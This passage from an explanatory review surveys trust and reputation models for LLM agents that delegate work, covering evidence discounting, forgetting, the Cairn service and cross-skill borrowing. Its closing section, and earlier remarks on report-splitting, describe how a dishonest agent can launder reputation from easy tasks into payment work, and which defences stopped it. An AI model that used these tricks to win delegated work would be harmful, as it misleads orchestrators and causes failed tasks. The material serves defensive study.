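The orchestrator's opinion of the partner is now (0.45, 0.05, 0.50), with an expected reliability of 0.70. Distrust of the adviser does not become distrust of the partner, because the orchestrator learns little from an unreliable adviser's praise and has no reason to assume the opposite.

*Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) uses a later version of the rule, which multiplies by the adviser's expected reliability instead of by belief alone. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected reliability is 0.7 and the result is (0.525, 0.058, 0.417). The two rules differ most for an adviser with no record. The original rule discards that adviser's report completely, while the later rule keeps half of the report's belief and disbelief.

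### Adding independent evidence

The orchestrator now tries the partner on four coding tasks of its own, and the partner succeeds at three. To fuse this experience with the adviser's report, the orchestrator expresses both as numbers of successes and failures and adds them. For any opinion, the number of successes is twice the belief divided by the uncertainty, and the number of failures is twice the disbelief divided by the uncertainty. The discounted report of (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) is therefore equivalent to 1.8 successes and 0.2 failures.

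Adding the orchestrator's 3 successes and 1 failure gives 4.8 successes and 1.2 failures, which corresponds to the opinion (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). Its uncertainty of 0.25 is lower than the discounted report's 0.50 and the 0.33 that the orchestrator's four tasks alone would have given.

This addition is valid only if the two sources are independent. If the adviser's ten tasks had included the orchestrator's four, the orchestrator would have counted those four twice. Agents can easily make this mistake when they share a memory or repeat each other's reports, because one log can reach an orchestrator through several advisers.

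Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller average opinions that depend on the same evidence, so two advisers who read the same log and reach the same opinion count as one. They compare the situation to a jury. Twelve jurors who have heard the same testimony do not have twelve times as much evidence as one, so adding jurors should not make the verdict more certain.

### Advice is a domain of its own

The adviser's six accurate reports in eight were about other agents' work, so they don't show whether the adviser can write code itself. Jøsang calls trust in someone's recommendations referral trust, and trust in their ability to do the job functional trust. A neighbour who can't fix a car may still know which mechanics in town are good, while a skilled mechanic may know nothing about the others or prefer not to recommend a competitor.

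A chain of advice therefore needs referral trust at every link except the last, which needs functional trust. In the example, the orchestrator trusts the adviser to report on coding agents, and the adviser trusts the partner to write code. All the links must also concern the same subject, because the adviser's accuracy about coding agents may not extend to payment agents.

Some reputation systems assume that agents that behave honestly in transactions also report honestly on other agents. Škorić and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails. The orchestrator can avoid relying on it by keeping a separate record for the adviser's reports.

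Wang and colleagues treat each adviser's report on a provider as a service that can turn out well or badly, and they compare it with the results the trustor later gets from that provider. The more certain a report was, the more weight it carries in judging the adviser. Suppose a provider succeeds ten times in ten after two advisers predicted failure, one from a single bad experience and the other from 100. Both were wrong, but the certainties of their reports are 0.25 and 0.99, so the second adviser loses almost four times as much credit.

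### What half-trusted evidence is worth

Škorić and colleagues argue that standard discounting has no clear meaning in terms of evidence. In the example above, the adviser's report on ten tasks was worth only two after discounting. A report of 900 successes in 1,000 tasks would be worth just under three. An adviser with a belief of 0.6 can never contribute more than three tasks' worth of evidence, however much it has seen.

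The result also depends on whether the adviser combines its results before reporting them. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday and tells Alice about both days. Alice reaches a different conclusion if she discounts the two results separately than if Bob combines them first.

The same problem affects the partner's record. The orchestrator counts the ten coding tasks as two if an adviser sends them in one report, but as five if the adviser sends a separate report for each task. An adviser could therefore more than double its influence by splitting one report into many.

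Their repair, Evidence-Based Subjective Logic, discounts the evidence instead of the opinion. The orchestrator chooses a fraction between 0 and 1 based on how much it trusts the adviser, then multiplies the reported successes and failures by it. With a fraction of 0.6, the adviser's 9 successes and 1 failure become 5.4 and 0.6. The resulting opinion is (0.675, 0.075, 0.25), whether the adviser sends these results in one report or ten.

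Škorić and colleagues tested both rules on a small made-up network in which a report passed through several agents. When they increased the negative evidence at the far end tenfold, the amount reaching the other end rose tenfold under the new rule, from 37.5 to 374.9, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 under standard discounting. They also ran the new rule on records of 44,796 interactions from the file-sharing program Tribler. The calculation settled after 47 rounds, while a comparable one with the standard rule had not settled after 1,000.

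These tests show that the repaired rule is consistent and practical, but not that its answers are more accurate, because, as Škorić and colleagues acknowledge, there was no true answer to compare them with. Their theory also doesn't specify which fraction to use. The orchestrator could use its belief in the adviser, the square root of that belief or the adviser's expected reliability.

The limit in the standard rule also has an advantage. Suppose the orchestrator thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser keeps a real log and a 40% chance that it makes its reports up. A longer log should not make the orchestrator think fabrication is less likely, so it should stay quite uncertain however many tasks the adviser claims to have seen. Standard discounting preserves this uncertainty, while the repaired rule would count 10,000 reported tasks as 6,000 real ones and leave almost none.

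*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) takes a similar view and requires that the trustor's belief in a claim never exceed its belief in the source. Škorić and colleagues reject this requirement because, in their theory, complete certainty represents infinite evidence, and a fraction of infinity is still infinite.

The disagreement is about what it means to half-trust an adviser. The repaired rule fits an adviser that makes occasional independent mistakes, because most of its evidence is good. The standard rule fits an adviser that may not be honest at all, although it still rewards splitting a report into pieces. For an LLM adviser, the orchestrator may be able to reduce doubt about honesty by checking a few log entries.

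### Forgetting old evidence

The beta model assumes that the partner's success rate never changes. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. When a new result arrives, the orchestrator multiplies the old counts by this factor before adding the result. All results count equally if the factor is 1, but older results count less as it decreases, until only the latest counts at 0.

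With forgetting, the order of results matters. At a forgetting factor of 0.9, the partner's expected reliability at coding is 0.84 if its one failure came first and 0.77 if it came last. Without forgetting, it is 0.83 in both cases.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, criticise this method, which they call exponential decay because a result's weight shrinks by the same proportion at each step. In their example, an agent succeeds five times and then fails once. The ordinary beta model still puts the probability of success at 0.75. With a decay factor of 0.5, the estimate falls to just under 0.5, so one failure almost cancels five successes.

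Decay also limits how certain a trustor can become. The weights of all past results add up to at most 1/(1 − factor), which is 10 for a factor of 0.9. A trustor would therefore be no more certain about an agent with 10,000 coding tasks than about one with ten tasks counted at full weight. This is a serious loss if the agent's reliability is stable. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that the literature gives no sound method for choosing the factor.

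They prefer to model change directly with a hidden Markov model, in which the agent switches between several internal states, each with its own success rate, and the trustor sees only the results. In their example, one state produces mostly successes and has a 1% chance of ending at each step, while the other is less stable and produces failures 95% of the time. They used such models to calculate the error that exponential decay introduces, and found that the error depends heavily on how stable the agent is. But a trustor would have to estimate the success rates and switching probabilities from data, and ten coding tasks are far too few.

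Wang and colleagues keep the discounting but avoid having to set the factor by hand. They treat the agent's past record as if it were an adviser predicting the agent's current behaviour. The record keeps its weight as long as it predicts well, so it loses weight if the agent starts to behave differently.

Systems also differ in how they adjust the estimate when an agent is idle. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution*, the gap between an agent's score and 0.5 halves every 30 days. After 30 days without work, the partner's raw coding score of 0.9 would fall to 0.7, and its payment score of 0.3 would rise to 0.4 even though it had made no payments.

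*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, avoids this by shrinking both parameters of the beta distribution in proportion. The coding parameters of 10 and 2 might become 5 and 1, which keeps the expected reliability at 0.833 but lowers the certainty. But an agent idle for a year then keeps its old score on almost no evidence. Letting the score drift toward the base rate may be easier to defend than either method, because an orchestrator with no recent evidence about an agent should expect it to perform like a typical one.

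### When the model changes overnight

Gradually forgetting old evidence works badly when a provider replaces the model behind an agent's name, because the agent's abilities may change all at once.

Suppose a partner with a long record of 90% success switches to a model that succeeds half the time. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the orchestrator's estimate starts at about 0.83 and is still about 0.62, on average, after ten more tasks. The orchestrator should expect five of those tasks to fail. Without forgetting, a record of 900 successes in 1,000 tasks would keep the estimate at about 0.90 after the same ten tasks.

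*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a trust layer for networks of agents. When an agent's model version changes, all earlier evidence about it expires, and the agent has to be validated again before it regains its standing. The paper describes the problem as "it got worse overnight" and argues that no current protocol can detect it.

A complete reset solves the problem but discards useful evidence. A new version of a good coding model is probably still good at coding, so the old record remains somewhat useful, like evidence from a related domain. A reset also erases bad records. And a provider could change an agent's abilities by changing only its scaffold, which wouldn't trigger a reset because the model version would stay the same.

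The reset also works only if the provider discloses the change. Otherwise, the orchestrator has to infer it from results. Comparing new results directly with old ones can reveal a change much faster than tracking the long-run average. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has less than a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing five or more of ten tasks. Five failures in ten are therefore a strong sign that the agent or the work has changed, even if the average has barely moved.

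### Cairn, a shared reputation system for agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these ideas in Cairn, a working reputation service for AI agents. An agent can look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1 and a weight, which is full for direct use and half for inspection without use. For users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a small language model can write the ratings automatically.

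Cairn starts from the beta model with a uniform prior and halves the weight of old ratings every three days. It then calculates a confidence value, n/(n + 3), where n is the remaining weight of the ratings. The lower the confidence, the further it moves the expected reliability toward 0.5.

If Cairn received the partner's ten coding results today at full weight, the expected reliability would be 0.83, the confidence 0.77 and the published score 0.76. Without new ratings, the score would fall to 0.68 after three days and 0.55 after nine. By then the confidence would be below 0.3, the level at which Cairn stops recommending an agent by default. Such fast forgetting suits services that change often, but it also lowers the score of a reliable specialist just because few agents need it.

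Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with honest, faulty and dishonest agents, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For agents that failed at random, the final scores differed from the true success rates by only 0.017 on average. The scoring also flagged 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then started giving wrong answers. But the scores became useless when most raters were dishonest.

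How agents used the scores affected the scores themselves. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are correct.) When agents favoured partners with higher scores but still sometimes used the others, F1 was 0.94. When they used only partners above a fixed score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because agents stopped using low-rated partners, so no new evidence about them arrived and the old evidence faded. An orchestrator that lets old evidence fade therefore has to keep testing agents it distrusts, ideally on tasks where failure does little harm.

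Cairn can also search for a suitable tool from a description of a task. In a test on 894 past tasks, the tool or data source that the agent had used appeared among the top five results 65% of the time. Tools and data sources with mostly bad ratings appeared there only 34% of the time. A bad agent may therefore be missing from the results even though Cairn has warnings about it.

In a larger trial, Chard and colleagues rated 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by having a language model score about three comments from each. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' popularity on the site (0.02 to 0.03). A second language model rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its scores correlated strongly with the first model's (0.85).

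The trial shows that popularity is a poor substitute for a judgment of quality. The trial is weaker evidence about trustworthiness, because the judges rated what agents wrote and nobody delegated work to the agents. Two language models can also share blind spots, so their agreement does not prove that the ratings are accurate.

Cairn's records do not include the model version behind an agent, so a new model inherits its predecessor's ratings until they fade. Cairn's main score also combines all of an agent's results, so it would mix the partner's coding and payment records. Raters can still label the type of task, and agents can search by label or read the reasons behind a rating. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* instead keeps a separate score for each domain and transfers no evidence between them, so an agent with a thousand successful coding tasks starts at 0.5 on its first payment.

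## When a record in one domain should count in another

An orchestrator with one more invoice to pay should estimate a 60% chance that the payment will succeed if it pools all 20 tasks in the partner's record. If it counts only the ten payments, it should estimate 30%. It can also count the payments in full and the coding tasks at a discount, which gives an estimate between the two.

The best choice depends on how many payments the orchestrator has seen and whether agents that are good at coding also tend to be good at payments. Xia and Wang studied this with a single formula that covers all three approaches.

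### One formula for three kinds of score

Xia and Wang write R(i | k) for the trust to place in agent i on a task that needs skill k. Ideally, this equals the agent's true success rate at that skill, which nobody can observe. They assume that a program can check every result, so every logged success is real and only attempts are scarce.

Their estimate of R(i | k) is a weighted average over all the agent's skills:

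estimate of R(i | k) = Σⱼ w(k, j) · n(i, j) · o(i, j) / Σⱼ w(k, j) · n(i, j)

Here n(i, j) is the number of times agent i has attempted skill j, and o(i, j) is its average score on those attempts. The coupling strength w(k, j) is the weight, from 0 to 1, given to an attempt at skill j in an estimate for skill k. Attempts at skill k itself have a weight of 1.

For the partner's payments, the formula becomes (3 + 9w) / (10 + 10w). The estimate is 0.30 with no borrowing (w = 0) and 0.60 with full pooling (w = 1). A coupling strength of 0.1 makes the ten coding tasks count as one task with a score of 0.9, so the estimate is 3.9/11, or 0.355. At that strength, the payment record also lowers the coding estimate from 0.90 to 0.845. These figures leave out the beta model's uniform prior, which would make the payment estimates 0.33 for w = 0, 0.38 for w = 0.1 and 0.59 for w = 1.

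Xia and Wang compare four ways of setting the weights. A weight of 0 between all skills gives fully separate scores, and a weight of 1 gives one global score. Their "conditional" version sorts the skills into groups beforehand, then uses a fixed weight within each group and a weight of 0 between groups. Their "adaptive" version sets the weight for each pair of skills in proportion to their correlation across agents, or to 0 if the correlation is negative.

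A given coupling strength has a larger effect when there is less direct evidence. If the partner had attempted only one payment and failed, a coupling strength of 0.1 would raise its payment estimate from 0 to 0.45. If it had attempted 100 payments and succeeded at 30, the same coupling strength would raise the estimate only from 0.300 to 0.306. If it had never attempted a payment, the estimate would be 0.90 at any coupling strength above zero, which a dishonest agent can exploit.

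### Why a little borrowing can help

An estimate of a partner's success rate on payments is mostly luck if it is based on only one or two payments. Counting the partner's coding tasks too reduces this random error, called variance, but pulls the estimate toward the partner's coding rate, which introduces bias if the two rates differ.

The table shows how the two combine if the partner's true success rates are 0.9 at coding and 0.3 at payments, and the orchestrator has seen ten coding tasks. Each entry is the typical error of the payment estimate (the root mean square error).

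| Payments seen | No borrowing | Coupling strength 0.1 | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

After one payment, a little borrowing reduces the error even though the partner is far worse at payments than at coding, because without borrowing the estimate can only be 0 or 1. By ten payments the benefit is gone. Full pooling does badly in every row, but it would be the best choice if the partner were equally good at both skills. If the true rate were 0.9 for payments too, full pooling's error after one payment would be 0.09, compared with 0.30 without borrowing.

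The uniform prior would do better than borrowing in the first row, with an error of 0.20, because it pulls the estimate toward 0.5 instead of 0.9. But a prior can't help an orchestrator choose between two agents with equally long records, because it shifts both estimates without changing their order. Borrowed evidence can change the order, which is the use Xia and Wang intend.

### Routing regret

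Xia and Wang judge estimates by the choices they lead to. For each skill, the orchestrator picks the agent with the highest estimate. Routing regret is the best agent's true success rate at that skill minus the chosen agent's, averaged over all skills.

Suppose the partner agent's true success rate is 90% on coding tasks and 30% on payments, while a rival's is 60% on coding and 70% on payments. The partner averages 60% and the rival 65%, so an orchestrator that keeps one score per agent sends everything to the rival. Compared with choosing the better agent for each task, it loses 30 percentage points on coding and none on payments, for an average regret of 15 points across the two skills. With accurate separate scores, it would send coding to the partner and payments to the rival, and its regret would be zero.

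Regret depends only on which agent gets the work, so an orchestrator that badly overestimates every agent still has zero regret if it ranks them correctly. The measure also gives every skill equal weight, regardless of how often it comes up or how much harm a failure does.

To see when borrowing lowers regret, Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills, divided into two groups of correlated skills, and ran 500 trials for each setting. Borrowing helped most when agents differed widely and the orchestrator had seen each agent attempt each skill only once. In that setting, borrowing cut regret by about 40%, from 0.176 with separate scores to 0.107. The two methods' results converged as the orchestrator saw more attempts, and a single global score was good enough when the agents were similar.

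A coupling strength of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit of borrowing evidence across skills. In a run with two perfectly correlated skills, it reduced regret from 0.160 without borrowing to 0.109. Weak coupling is probably enough because one pass-or-fail attempt leaves many agents tied, and even lightly weighted evidence can break a tie.

The conditional version had an advantage in this simulation because Xia and Wang gave it the correct groups. When the skills in a group were unrelated, its borrowing made routing worse by 0.018. The adaptive version did no harm at any level of correlation they tried, but it has to learn the correlations from data, which takes many agents. If a log covers 14 agents and two skills have a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.81, even if each agent's success rates are known exactly.

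### Fourteen agents on AppWorld

Xia and Wang then tested on real data whether choosing agents by skill helps. They used published logs of 14 agents that each attempted the same 168 AppWorld tasks. They sorted the tasks by main app into seven skills, such as Spotify, Venmo and phone, averaging 24 tasks each.

Sending each task to the best agent for its app, instead of sending every task to the agent with the best overall record, raised the average score by 0.041, from 0.743 to 0.784. On a stricter pass-or-fail measure, the success rate rose from 0.488 to 0.542. On a separate, harder set of 380 tasks, the score rose by only 0.010, less than the 0.03 that Xia and Wang consider worthwhile.

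Xia and Wang say the gains were small because the agents were alike. Two agents' scores on the same app typically differed by 0.22, compared with 0.6 in the simulation where borrowing did best. Agents that were good with one app also tended to be good with the others. When Xia and Wang divided the 168 tasks by difficulty, the correlation between apps fell and the gains rose.

| Task set | Attempts per agent and app | Average correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
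|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 tasks | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

The gain may also reflect luck, because Xia and Wang used the same logs to pick the best agent for each app and to score it. Measured this way, the gain can never be negative. If 14 equally good agents each passed half of their tasks at random, picking the best one for each app afterwards would appear to raise the success rate by about 0.11. Luck had less effect in the real logs, because the agents differed in overall ability and attempted the same tasks, but it could still account for much of the gain.

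The table fits this explanation too, since the gains are largest in the three sets with the fewest attempts and smallest in the set with the most. Short records also make skills look less correlated than they are. Choosing the winners on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the gain is real.

The AppWorld comparison also involved no borrowing. With 24 attempts per skill, separate scores were already fairly accurate, so borrowing would have had little to improve. The evidence that borrowing helps therefore comes from simulation.

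### When one score is enough

A single score loses nothing if the same agent is best at everything. If the rival succeeded in 95% of coding tasks and 80% of payments, an orchestrator could send it all the work and never consult a breakdown. Xia and Wang recommend choosing by skill only if existing logs meet three conditions:

- Different agents are best at different skills.
- Choosing by skill raises the average score by at least 0.03.
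- Choosing the best agent for every single task would raise it by at least 0.05.

The test is cheap because it needs no new runs, though luck can inflate both gains.

A score good enough for choosing between agents may be too crude for deciding whether to delegate at all. The improved rival's overall success rate is 87.5%, but it fails one payment in five. An orchestrator that could pay the invoice itself needs to know the rival's failure rate on payments.

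In Xia and Wang's proposal, an orchestrator scores an agent's skills separately and borrows evidence between them. The more closely two skills are correlated, the less the orchestrator gains from separate scores, but the more it can infer about one skill from the agent's record in the other. Borrowing is therefore most useful when skills form groups, with strong correlation inside each group and large differences between groups. Xia and Wang give the example of an agent with a good record on Venmo and few attempts on Splitwise, an app for sharing expenses. An orchestrator could reasonably borrow between those two and ignore the agent's record with Spotify.

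### A system that never borrows

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a program that decides what to keep when agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory. The program keeps each agent's record in one domain separate from its record in others. It scores each claim by averaging how recent the claim is, how strong its verified evidence is and how often the agent has been right in that domain. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps both claims.

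Suppose a pharmacy agent with a trust score of 0.9 in medicine and a coding agent new to medicine disagree about a dose, with equally recent and well-supported claims. The coding agent starts at the neutral value of 0.5, so the pharmacy agent's claim scores 0.13 higher and wins. If the program instead used the coding agent's overall record of 0.95, the gap would shrink to 0.02 and the conflict would remain unresolved. A main reason the paper gives for isolation is that a reputation from one area should not override a specialist in another. Isolation also limits how much influence a compromised agent can gain.

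*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* reports a test on synthetic data in which track records helped. The program decided 58% of cases and wrongly replaced a correct value in 12.7% of those. With every agent's trust fixed at 0.5, it decided only 33% of cases and made that error in 15.5% of them. But the paper includes no version that shares trust between domains, so its results don't show whether sharing is better or worse than keeping each domain's trust separate.

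Keeping trust records separate by domain does relatively little harm in a shared memory, because the program can keep two conflicting claims and wait for better evidence. But an orchestrator with an invoice due on Friday has to choose an agent to pay it. If coding and payment performance are correlated on its platform, ignoring an agent's excellent coding record wastes useful information. Only records of skill should be separated this way, since broken rules belong in one log for all domains.

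### Earlier ways to connect several scores

Researchers were working on this problem long before LLM agents existed. One early system, Sabater and Sierra's ReGreT, combines the trustor's own experience with witness reports and an analysis of the trustee's social network, according to *Survey of trust models in different network domains* (2010). Sabater and Sierra also rated separate aspects of a contract, such as delivery date and quality. In *Rumours and Reputation*, Reece, Rogers and colleagues point out that Sabater and Sierra combined these ratings by rules of thumb, and propose a method that follows from probability theory.

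One method compares the outcomes of two parts of the same job. If ten jobs each required a script and a payment, the orchestrator would count the jobs in which both parts succeeded, both failed, only the script succeeded, or only the payment succeeded. These four counts give each part's success rate and show how closely the two outcomes are linked.

Ignoring a positive correlation between parts of a contract makes the trustor overconfident about the value of the whole. In an example from Reece and colleagues, two parts are equally valuable and the trustor is equally uncertain about each. If it treats them as independent, it calculates a variance of 0.4 for the contract's value, but the true variance is 0.8 if they are perfectly correlated.

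This version works only if every agent has observed the same aspects. Reece, Roberts and colleagues remove that restriction in *A Multi-Dimensional Trust Model for Heterogeneous Contract Observations*. In their example, an agent wants to buy video, audio and data services from one supplier, but one adviser has used only the audio and another has used audio and video. They combine such reports with a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements. In their simulations, the resulting estimates typically contained three times as much information as estimates from separate beta models. Some of that difference arose because they widened the uncertainty of the separate models to allow for any possible correlation.

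These correlations describe a single supplier, whose audio and video may fail together because they run on the same network. The partner's 20 tasks were separate jobs, so they contain no paired results like these. An orchestrator has to compare many agents to learn whether those that are good at coding also tend to be good at payments.

Hierarchical Bayesian models treat each agent as one draw from a population and learn about the population and the agent at the same time. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Trust Model based on Reputation and Group Behaviour* (Teacy, Jennings and colleagues, 2008) presents one called HABIT. Its upper level describes how trustees behave in general and how informative each source of reputation is (*On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World*, 2021). In experiments, HABIT predicted a trustee's performance up to twice as accurately as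 a leading earlier model.

The same structure could connect skills. Suppose agents on a platform average 0.7 at coding and 0.5 at payments, with an equal spread in both and a correlation of 0.6 between them. An agent whose true coding rate is 0.9 is 0.2 above average, so the best guess for its payments rate is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.62. Xia and Wang's formula would carry over the raw 0.9.

The raw success rate can mislead when one skill is harder for everyone. Suppose the typical agent succeeds in 90% of coding tasks and 30% of payments, the same rates as the partner. A coupling strength of 0.1 would raise the partner's payment estimate to 0.355, putting it ahead of a rival with the same payment record and no coding record. A hierarchical model would leave both at about 0.30, because average coding performance is no reason to expect above-average payment performance.

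A trustor can also judge an agent by the records of similar agents, instead of by the agent's own record in other domains. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) proposes a way to do this for a stranger with no record. The trustor groups the agents it has dealt with by their features, then judges the stranger by how well agents in the stranger's groups have done. In the paper's example, a reader might expect more of an unrated jazz album review if the reviewer usually writes about high-quality audio equipment than if the reviewer usually writes about video games.

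In the second case, expertise in one area lowers expectations in another. Xia and Wang's adaptive version ignores negative correlations, so it would miss this effect. For LLM agents, the obvious features are the underlying model and the scaffold. Agents that share both may resemble each other far more than two people who share a hobby, in which case Liu and colleagues' method could work better for agents than for people.

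Cerutti and colleagues approach the problem through subjective logic. The trustor holds one opinion about the trustee, which comes from its record, and a second opinion about whether that record applies in the present context. They set four requirements for combining the two:

- If the trustor is certain that the record applies, its opinion of the trustee stays the same.
- If it is certain that the record does not apply, the result is complete disbelief.
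- If it has no idea whether the record applies, the result is complete uncertainty.
- The result never contains more belief than the original opinion.

None of the 11 existing operators they checked meets all four, so they define a new one.

The second requirement suits their sensor in the sandstorm, because the sandstorm is a reason to expect a false reading. It doesn't suit an orchestrator deciding whether to apply the partner's coding record to payments, because even a complete lack of relation between the two skills is no reason to expect the payment to fail. The third requirement works better there, because under complete uncertainty the orchestrator uses the base rate for payment agents. Cerutti and colleagues don't specify how to work out the second opinion. One way would be to measure a correlation across many agents.

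### Where one domain ends and another begins

Someone has to define the domains before an orchestrator can keep separate scores for them or use a score from one in another. Suppose the partner's ten payments were five refunds and five invoices, and all three successes were refunds. Its record is then 3 of 5 for refunds and 0 of 5 for invoices, which looks like a good reason to send it only refunds.

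Even if the partner were equally good at both, all three successes would fall into the same group of five one time in six. Under the beta model, the 95% interval for its success rate is 0.22 to 0.88 for refunds and 0.00 to 0.46 for invoices. These intervals overlap, and the one for refunds is wider than the interval for all payments together, which is 0.11 to 0.61. Narrower domains leave less evidence for each estimate. But if the partner really cannot pay invoices, an orchestrator that uses the broader domain will be too optimistic when it expects a 30% chance of success.

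The AppWorld study shows how labels can miss relevant abilities. Xia and Wang labelled each task by its main app, even if it needed several, and did not treat difficulty as part of the skill. On the harder set, choosing the best agent for each app gained only 0.010, while choosing the best for each task would have gained 0.25. Some of the larger gain is luck, since one of 14 agents will often pass a task by chance. The rest may reflect abilities that the app labels don't capture, such as coordinating several apps in one task.

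Dividing tasks by conditions such as the tools an agent uses may be more useful than dividing them by subject matter. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* that an LLM agent's reliability can vary with the prompt, the context and the tools it uses. For example, an agent might handle every kind of payment through one bank's service but fail at all of them through another's.

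An orchestrator can avoid sharp boundaries between domains by giving more weight to past tasks that resemble the new one. *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling*, by Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues, describes each situation by a few features and calculates the distance between situations. The weight of a past result shrinks exponentially with its distance from the present case. Job size is measured by ratio, so 20 and 30 tons are much farther apart than 2,000 and 2,010. An orchestrator could treat payments the same way, with a 50-dollar invoice as far from a 100-dollar one as a 5,000-dollar invoice is from a 10,000-dollar one.

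Bradshaw and colleagues tested this in a simulation of an aid organisation that hires local transport firms after a disaster. The firms' reliability could depend on the type of cargo, its size and the quality of the roads. When these features mattered, models that used them clearly outperformed a model that kept a single score per firm. When reliability was the same in every situation, the single-score model did slightly better because it learned faster.

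However, the measure of distance has to be right. When all three features mattered but the measure gave too much weight to cargo type, the results got worse. The model stores scores for typical situations, called reference points, and their placement also made a difference. A regular grid needed 2,197 points for each firm, while placing points only where jobs had occurred needed about 12 and worked slightly better. An orchestrator could likewise base its domains on the work it actually delegates instead of starting from a complete list of possible tasks.

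*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) applies a related idea to AI agents. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. TrustFlow describes the content of each interaction between agents with a vector of 384 numbers and gives each agent a reputation vector of the same size. The reputation vector's direction represents what the agent is known for, and its length represents how much reputation the agent has. Reputation spreads between agents much as importance spreads between web pages in Google's PageRank, but an interaction about medicine passes on mainly reputation for medicine. A user can then describe a task in ordinary words and find the agents whose vectors match it best.

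Seliuchenko argues against fixed domains because some agents fit more than one. With eight fixed domains, a biostatistics agent had to divide its reputation and ended up with 0.65 for medicine and only 0.10 for data science. In the 384-number version, its vector could point partly toward both. The measured alignments were 0.20 for medicine and 0.06 for data science. Both figures were lower, but data science counted for more relative to medicine.

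Seliuchenko compared the fixed-domain and continuous versions on 50 agents in eight domains, running ten searches and measuring the share of the top five results that belonged to the right domain. On 70 interactions with known content, the fixed-domain version scored 74% and the continuous version 68% to 72%. The continuous version reached 78% after Seliuchenko added 612 interactions whose topics TrustFlow could only estimate from the agents' profiles. The fixed-domain version could not use these interactions. Ten searches return 50 results, so each result is worth two percentage points and the scores differ by only a few results.

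The test also checked only whether an agent belonged to the right field, not whether it could do the work. TrustFlow gives more weight to frequent and paid interactions, but it does not count successes and failures. The partner's ten payment jobs would therefore add to its reputation for payments unless someone flagged the seven failures. A vector like this can help an orchestrator find agents that work on payments, but it still needs a record of results to choose among them.

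An agent's record is most useful if it lists individual tasks. An orchestrator can't tell from a total like "3 of 10 payments" whether invoices were the problem. If it stores each task's result with the app, the amount, the tools and the type of request, it can regroup the results as more arrive. It should then test any new grouping on later tasks, because if it tries enough labels, one will almost always happen to separate past successes from past failures.

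## How a good record can be misused in another domain

To get payment work, an agent can first complete a few easy formatting scripts. If the orchestrator borrows evidence across domains, those scripts raise its estimate of the agent's payment skill, even if the agent cannot make a payment. Xia and Wang call this reputation laundering. Proof that the record is authentic offers no protection, because the agent really did complete the scripts.

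### Why one easy task is enough

In Xia and Wang's formula, attempts at other skills count at the coupling strength w. Suppose an agent has completed B easy tasks with an average score of o and has never attempted a payment. Only the easy tasks remain in the formula:

estimate for payments = (w · B · o) / (w · B) = o

Both w and B cancel, so the agent's payment estimate is 1.0 whether it has one perfect script or 24, and whether the coupling strength is 0.1 or 0.001. The discount is meant to make borrowed evidence count for less than direct evidence, but it has no effect here because the agent has no direct evidence. The agent would therefore get the next invoice ahead of a payment specialist with 95 successes in 100 attempts.

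Xia and Wang tested the attack on the AppWorld logs by adding an attacker to the 14 real agents. The attacker had a perfect record with a note-taking app, no record on phone tasks and no ability to do them. Across the honest agents, scores on the two skills correlated at 0.86, so borrowing between them looked reasonable. Choosing agents by skill also produced a clear gain of 0.19 for this pair.

At a coupling strength of 0.1, the orchestrator gave the phone tasks to the attacker, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. That figure seems to cover only phone tasks, since a total loss on one of seven skills would raise the average over all seven by at most 0.14. The attack also worked for a new identity with eight note-taking tasks, and for an attacker that split 24 such tasks among up to six identities. The attack failed when the attacker had also tried phone tasks and failed them, because those failures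 counted at full weight.

The attacker also distorted the test of whether choosing agents by skill helps. Its perfect score made it look like the best single agent, so the apparent gain from choosing by skill fell from 0.19 to −0.06. An operator who trusted that result would have gone back to using one score per agent.

### Which defences worked

Limiting the number of easy tasks that count does not help, because the number cancels out. Capping the borrowed contribution failed in the test for the same reason. Xia and Wang's adaptive version, which borrows only between correlated skills, failed because these two skills are correlated among honest agents. A detector that flagged agents with perfect records on easy tasks and no attempts at the target skill found every attacker without false alarms, but its warnings help only if the orchestrator acts on them.

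The defence that worked was to stop the orchestrator from using an agent's record on other skills until the agent had attempted the target skill at least once. This brought regret from the attack back to 0 and kept the 0.19 gain from choosing agents by skill.

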